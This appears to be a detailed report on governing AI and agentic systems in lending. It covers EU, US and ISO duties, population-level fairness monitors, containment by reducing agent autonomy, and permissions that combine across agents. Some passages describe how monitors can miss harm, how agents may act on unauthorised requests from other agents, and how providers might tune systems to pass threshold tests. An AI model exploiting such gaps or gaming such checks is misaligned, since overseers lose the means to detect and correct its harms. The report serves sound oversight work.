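| Safety filter | Provider | Submit ordinary letters about debt | New refusals of rarer wording |
| Credit data | Credit agency | Confirm that every field arrives | A correctly formatted record for the wrong person |
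| Employer lookup | Software vendor | Look up ten known employers | Outdated records for other employers |
| Permission to release holds | Lender's IT staff | Release a hold on a dummy account | A fault that appears only under heavy use |
| Named owner | Lender's managers | Confirm that she still has the job | Whether she would act on an alarm |

The list helps after an incident too. If the credit agency changes its data format, the lender can look up every system that uses the data instead of waiting for each one to fail. But the list can include only dependencies the lender knows about. The employer lookup may use another company's model that the vendor has never mentioned.

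Passing these checks shows that the parts are available and behave as expected on a few examples, but the lender's later decisions could still be wrong. Levy and Berger want anything an outsider can't verify, such as a supplier's private settings, recorded as unknown rather than as a pass.

The researchers built a prototype that assesses agents against such contracts, and it reached the expected finding in all six test scenarios. They wrote the scenarios and the expected findings themselves, and did not measure how many real failures the prototype would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The prototype also runs on a language model, so the changes it is meant to detect could affect its own assessments.

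### Duties under the EU's AI Act

If the lender operated in the European Union (EU), the AI Act would treat its credit assessments as high-risk. The high-risk category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the payment holds would probably fall outside it. The Act divides the main duties in operation like this:

| Subject | Provider of the high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, reduce and test for risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, and use suitable input data where it controls the data |
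| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Monitoring after release | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | Monitor use, inform the provider of problems, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Corrective action | Immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and inform deployers | Suspend use and inform the provider and authorities if the system may pose a serious risk |
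| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident | Inform the provider immediately, then the authorities |

Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in lending could qualify. Reporting deadlines are shorter for deaths and some other cases. Banks can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules already in financial law.

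The lender might have both sets of duties. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a credit-scoring system becomes the provider of that system, even though another company still controls the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the new provider needs. The lender could use that agreement to secure fixed versions of the model, notice of changes and permission to test it.

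The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess major risks and report serious incidents.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that European rules leave it unclear which changes count as "substantial" or "material". The European Commission's guidance includes a threshold based on computing power, which mainly suits retraining. A provider could change thousands of the lender's decisions by tightening a safety filter, which uses almost no computing power. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large change in capability should require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour should require updated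 documents, and any change to a component such as a filter should require a logged disclosure. They haven't settled where the thresholds should be, and providers might tune their systems to stay within the thresholds on the test questions.

### What US supervisors and states ask for

SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance on models from the Federal Reserve and other US banking agencies, would cover a conventional credit-scoring model that a bank bought from a vendor. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data and to monitor whether it remains accurate and suitable. The bank should also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. If performance deteriorates, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. For a bought model, that may mean correcting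 its outputs or replacing it.

None of this is binding, and it doesn't cover the lender's rented language model because generative and agentic AI are excluded. Lending law still applies, and the agencies expect banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for excluded systems. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

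On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess those systems. Following a presidential order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. Under the framework, risk depends on the consequences of failure and how much authority a system has, rather than on how advanced it is, so a simple agent that can place payment holds could need stricter controls than a powerful model that only drafts internal memos.

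The framework allows for more frequent testing and monitoring when a bank relies on a model that a supplier keeps updating. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

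Three states have laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws focus on catastrophic risks, so the lender can't rely on them to reveal an update that makes a model refuse more self-employed people.

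### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct weaknesses. An annex lists controls, including some for suppliers, and the organisation must state which it uses and why it leaves others out.

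An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The body's auditors read documents, interview staff and examine samples of records, and they usually return each year of the certificate's three-year term. A certificate is evidence that the organisation's system for managing AI, within a stated scope, met the standard when the auditors examined it.

The provider's certificate does not establish that a model is fair or safe. A provider could assess, approve and record an update as its procedures require, and the update could still double the lender's errors. The certificate may also cover a different part of the provider's business. The lender should ask for the certificate's scope, the list of controls and any unresolved findings, and should still test the model itself.

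The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that the ISO standards it assessed differed from the Act even on what counts as an AI system.

### Working controls or paperwork?

People who favour binding duties argue that without them, companies will neglect controls that cost money and expose mistakes. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which have left agentic AI out of their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

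Waymo's recalls offer some support for this view. The company had to file dated accounts of its faults and fixes, which outsiders could compare with later incidents. When its cars entered closed lanes again, California had the power to bar them from its freeways. The reporting duty and the regulator's power together made the failure harder to ignore, though reporting did not make the fix work.

Critics of detailed rules argue that a bank should focus its effort where its own risks are greatest. The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the looser model guidance as "necessary, practical and actionable" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The agencies cite 15 years of supervisory experience for the change, but the guidance includes no figures on whether banks that followed the old rules had fewer model failures.

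The evidence that duties can produce paperwork is stronger. New York City's hiring law has produced few public audits, and Facchini's results suggest that even a good audit may describe a model that has since changed. Detailed documents can also be unusable as evidence. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine providers published safety measurements, but OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5 did not identify which dated version had produced its results.

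Neither the Waymo case nor these studies compare similar companies with and without a duty, so they can't show how many errors a duty prevents. But they suggest that the duty's wording matters. A provider can satisfy a duty to "manage changes" with a policy document. Facchini would require providers to announce changes and identify the model version in every response, so that the lender could check the version automatically. The provider could still give the wrong version, so the lender would need to keep running its own tests.

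## When every control passes and the overall result is still unacceptable

An auditor could test every filter, monitor and supplied model at a lender, find that each one works, and still miss that the lender is refusing thousands of people it should approve. Most of these controls check one decision or one component against its own rule, and meeting all of those rules may not ensure a property of the whole system, such as similar approval rates across groups.

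### Equal scores, unequal approval rates

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, gives a simple counterexample. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin files, meaning sparse credit records that make estimates less certain. Each component of the lending system marks applicants down for uncertainty:

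score = estimated creditworthiness − *λ* × uncertainty

The component approves everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, and a larger *λ* makes it more cautious. The local control checks that applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every component always passes.

Suppose the lender's estimates follow a bell curve in both groups, with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, and the cut-off is 50. The uncertainty is 5 points for a thick file and 15 for a thin one. Approval rates then depend on *λ*:

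| *λ* | Approved, thick files | Approved, thin files | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 0 points |
| 0.2 | 82% | 76% | 6 points |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

When *λ* is 1, an applicant with an estimate of 58 scores 53 and gets a loan if her file is thick, but scores 43 and is refused if it is thin. The control never compares these two cases, because their scores differ.

Real credit data has the same weakness. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied credit records for 50 million US consumers. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped, because the main problem was the records. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the score equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

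The obvious objection to the counterexample is that its local control is poor. The lender could find the gap by comparing approval rates by group within any single component. The paper calls its result "deliberately modest", since it shows only that passing local controls does not logically guarantee an acceptable total.

But better local tests may not be enough either. Suppose an application has to get through five checks in turn, and each one passes 95% of group A and 93% of group B, which is within a fairness tolerance of 2 percentage points. If the checks are independent, 77.4% of group A and 69.6% of group B get through all five, a gap of almost 8 points.

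### Two simulations

The Santander researchers simulated 200 lending components over 400 steps, in 20 runs. Both groups had the same true creditworthiness, but estimates for the thin-file group were 2.2 times as noisy, close to the ratio that Blattner and Nelson estimate for minority mortgage applicants. All the components received the same signal about portfolio losses and became more cautious in response. The researchers set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap in approval rates between the groups.

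With local controls alone, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.41, even though no component broke its local rule. In the other version, a monitor measured the gap across the whole population. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the simulation cut the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

We can learn little about real lending from the size of these effects. The researchers' settings made the components more cautious at almost every step, so the gap was bound to grow. The containment was also idealised, because it measured the true gap directly, without delay or doubt about who belonged to which group. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not estimate what containment would cost a business.

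Their second simulation asked whether a monitor could give a warning before anything prohibited happened. It compared the current mix of decisions with the expected mix:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / ln 2

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. *M*₂ is 1 if the mixes match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the lender expects 60% approvals, 38% refusals and 2% holds, but approvals fall to 50% and refusals rise to 48%. *M*₂ falls only to about 0.993. That is still a clear signal, because chance alone would keep *M*₂ above about 0.997 in 19 out of 20 samples of 400 decisions. But a manager who saw "99.3% normal" on a dashboard would probably ignore it, so the lender has to use its own data to set the alarm level.

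In the simulation, *M*₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers had set both monitors to raise false alarms in at most 5% of runs without drift. However, they had built the drift so that the mix of harmless decisions changed for 70 steps before prohibited actions became more common. Nearly all the extra warning came from that first stage, so *M*₂ would not provide it for a fault that began with prohibited actions.

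*M*₂ can also miss harm altogether. If the lender starts refusing reliable thin-file applicants and approving the same number of unreliable thick-file ones, the overall mix stays the same. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues have not tested either method in a working bank. They propose field trials that would compare *M*₂ with simpler tools, including CUSUM charts and the population stability index. They also want outside academics involved.

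### Shared models and repeated rejection

Components can fail together from a common cause, such as a shared model, shared data or a shared supplier. Buying from different suppliers may not prevent this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while the typical range among people is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts with an error correlation of 0.77 cuts the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

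When many organisations use similar systems, a person whom one system wrongly rejects may be rejected by the others too. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be harmful.

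There is also evidence from real applications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models used the results to recommend them or not. On average the models turned down 41.8% of applications:

| Positions applied to | Turned down for all of them | Expected if decisions were independent, at the average rate |
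|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

The last column is a rough calculation because some positions are harder to get than others. The researchers allowed for this in their own comparison and still found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. One likely reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a single session could affect almost a year of applications.

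Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of these rejections were mistakes. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and each applicant was recommended by at least 52. People turned down everywhere they applied might have succeeded elsewhere if they had known where to apply.

Some people can benefit when organisations use similar systems. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm could hire only one person. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got them at firms they liked better, because the most favoured people had more offers to choose from. But the best-qualified applicants were less likely to find a job than when firms used different models.

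The same concentration of harm can occur inside one organisation. Suppose the lender has a million customers and four systems, for loans, credit limits, payment holds and debt collection. Each system makes a harmful error on 1% of customers a year, which is within its own limit. If the errors are independent, about 590 customers are harmed by two or more systems. If all four systems misread the same kind of record, the same 10,000 customers could be harmed by all four, even though each system's error rate is still 1%.

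To detect this, the lender has to count errors per customer as well as per decision. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, the observed share was roughly three times the expected share.

### Permissions that combine

Suppose one of the lender's agents is allowed to update customers' phone numbers, and another is allowed to release a held payment only after the customer confirms it by text. If the first agent accepts a false number, the second may text a fraudster and release the money when the fraudster confirms. The logs would show two permitted actions, even though the customer never agreed to the payment.

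*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden result alone but able to reach it together. The proof needs only three capabilities, the third of which becomes available when the first two are both present. A diagram with an arrow from each permission to whatever it enables will miss this because neither permission enables the result alone, so the diagram needs a link that requires both.

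Such joint requirements appeared in 42.6% of the 900 records of multi-tool tasks that Spera examined. The records came from ordinary benchmark tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often combinations are dangerous. A provisional patent covers the method, so Spera may have a commercial interest in it.

Delegation can also lead to an unacceptable result when every control passes, because an agent may carry out a request from a second agent that had no right to make it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents tend to assume that requests from other agents are authorised. Each step should therefore check the authority of the person on whose behalf the work began.

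Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested software that compares each request with what an agent has already done in the session and blocks prohibited combinations. On an idle computer, 99% of these checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds. But they got in the way of useful work, lowering the agents' usefulness score across 949 test cases by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

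### Feedback between systems, and outcomes without an owner

Suppose the lender's fraud system mistakenly holds a customer's payment, so she misses a card bill. The credit system cuts her limit because of the missed bill. Her next purchase uses most of her available credit, which looks suspicious, so the fraud system places another hold. Every step after the first mistake may follow the rules, and testing each system on its own inputs would not reveal the loop.

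Groups of AI models that discuss decisions can also behave unlike their members. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three models discuss people's finances until they agreed on a prediction. The researchers then measured the gap in accuracy between men and women:

| Group | Gap for each model alone (points) | Gap after discussion, in two formats (points) |
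|---|---|---|
| First | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Second | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |

Across 20 groups, discussion typically reduced this gap slightly, but on some measures bias increased as much as tenfold. The examples in the table come from a test on only 488 people, so changes of two or three points could be chance. There is still reason to test the group itself, because the members' scores did not reliably predict the group's. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) also reports that conversation between agents could spread a stereotyped answer to more than 80% of them.

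When harm arises this way, each manager may have good evidence that somebody else is responsible. The head of fraud can show that holds met their objective, and the head of credit can show the same for limits. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes have no single point of failure. The lender can still name someone in advance who answers for customers' overall treatment and has the authority to change both systems.

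### Controlling the whole

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four conditions for controlling a process, based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. At the lender they might look like this:

| Condition | What the lender needs | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | A limit on the gap in approval rates between thin and thick files | Agreement on who sets the limit |
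| Observation | Approval rates by group across all its systems | Data on some customers, or enough cases in small groups |
| Action | Software that can restrict any component | Control over decisions that bypass the software |
| A model of the process | A map of what the components share and how they affect one another | Dependencies that nobody has disclosed |

Dobbe argues that the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used illegitimate data, had no safeguards and took no account of what an accusation would do to a family. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and some lost their homes.

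A population-level limit needs a number, and engineers should not choose it alone. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose that senior management and the board approve the policy and that risk staff challenge the measurements. Their limit of 5 percentage points was a simulation setting, not a legal standard.

US lenders currently have little clear guidance from federal regulators, and they may wait a long time for a numerical standard. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing claims that a neutral-looking rule harms one group disproportionately. In October 2026, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in the main fair-lending regulation, according to a statement from a group that represents the plaintiffs, *Trump Administration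 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

**Choosing the population.** A limit on the overall result can miss violations within parts of the population. Across the positions in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions. The lender therefore needs limits for each product and region as well as an overall limit.

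**Mapping dependencies.** The Santander proposal includes a graph of the models, data, tools and feedback signals that agents share, and of who can delegate work to whom. This would help the lender find every system that a faulty income field affects. Using the graph to list every dangerous combination would be less practical, because fifty permissions make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Staff would do better to start with the results they most want to prevent and work backwards to the permissions that could produce them.

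**Reducing authority after an alarm.** In the Santander design, each agent has one of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person reviews every output before it takes effect, and at the highest, people only check exceptions and review decisions afterwards. An alarm can lower an agent's level immediately, but raising it requires a person's approval. Containment starts with closer monitoring and can end with a controlled shutdown. Containment works only if all important actions pass through the software that enforces the levels and the alarm arrives early enough to prevent harm.

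Stopping a component may not correct the gap. If thin-file applicants are losing out because *λ* is too high, the direct remedy is to lower *λ* or collect better evidence about them, perhaps from rent payments. The lender can't simply add points for a disadvantaged racial group, because US credit models are generally not allowed to use race as an input.

### The cost of false containment

Suppose the lender runs 20 population monitors, and each raises a false alarm once in 600 days. If the alarms are independent, the lender gets one every 30 days on average. After each one, staff review 3,000 refusals a day for three days while analysts look for the cause. At five minutes a case, that is 750 hours per false alarm and about 9,000 hours a year. About 110,000 customers a year also wait longer for an answer.

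If a real failure happens once a year, only about one containment in 13 will be justified, but that may still be worthwhile. If the failure would otherwise cause 300 wrongful refusals a day for a month, containing it on the first day spares about 8,700 people and takes roughly one hour of staff time per person spared. If it would cause only 10 a day, the staff time rises to more than 30 hours per person, and the lender should probably look for a response that needs less of it.

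One option is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a first alarm, staff could sample twice as many decisions, and the lender would reduce the system's authority only after a second alarm from different data. Waiting for the second alarm adds delay, so this approach suits a slowly widening approval gap better than a sudden surge in payment holds. The lender should also record what happens to customers during containment, because a slower process or an old scorecard may treat applicants with little credit history even worse.

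### Do existing frameworks already cover this?

Much of this is familiar to risk managers. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 says sound practice is to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes risk from interactions between models, from shared assumptions, data and methods, and from anything else that could affect several models at once. The guidance also says a bank's inventory of models should contain enough information to manage risk at both levels. A bank that followed this advice would check whether all its lending models respond to the same loss signal, as the simulated components did.

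Safety engineers concluded long ago that a system can be unsafe even when every part works as specified, because the parts can interact dangerously. Dobbe summarises Leveson's first lesson as "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A system with unreliable parts can also be safe if something contains their failures. COSO likewise judges internal control as a whole. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend several ordinary practices to groups of AI agents, including minimal permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers.

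The critics of new frameworks have a good case, at least for systems that one organisation controls. Fair-lending tests applied to the lender's total decisions would expose the gap in the counterexample without a new theory of AI agents. The harder problem is that organisations often apply broad principles one component at a time, because each component has its own owner, budget and test. SR 26-2 sets no measure or threshold for aggregate risk, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems most likely to call on one another.

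Reid and colleagues also identify differences between agents and people that old practices don't handle well. Agents can pass on an error faster than people can intervene, and thousands of copies can share one flaw, which a workforce of separate people would not. According to their report, an organisation can restrict all its own agents, but it needs agreements with other organisations to govern shared systems, and it may have no control over agents it meets on the open internet.

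No single lender can address repeated rejection across lenders. If five lenders use similar models and all refuse the same applicant, each sees only its own refusal, which may comply with its policy. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain suppliers' data, which can link one person's applications to many employers. In lending, a credit agency or a shared model supplier might be able to link applications in the same way, but someone would need the legal authority to use the records for this purpose and a reason to do so.
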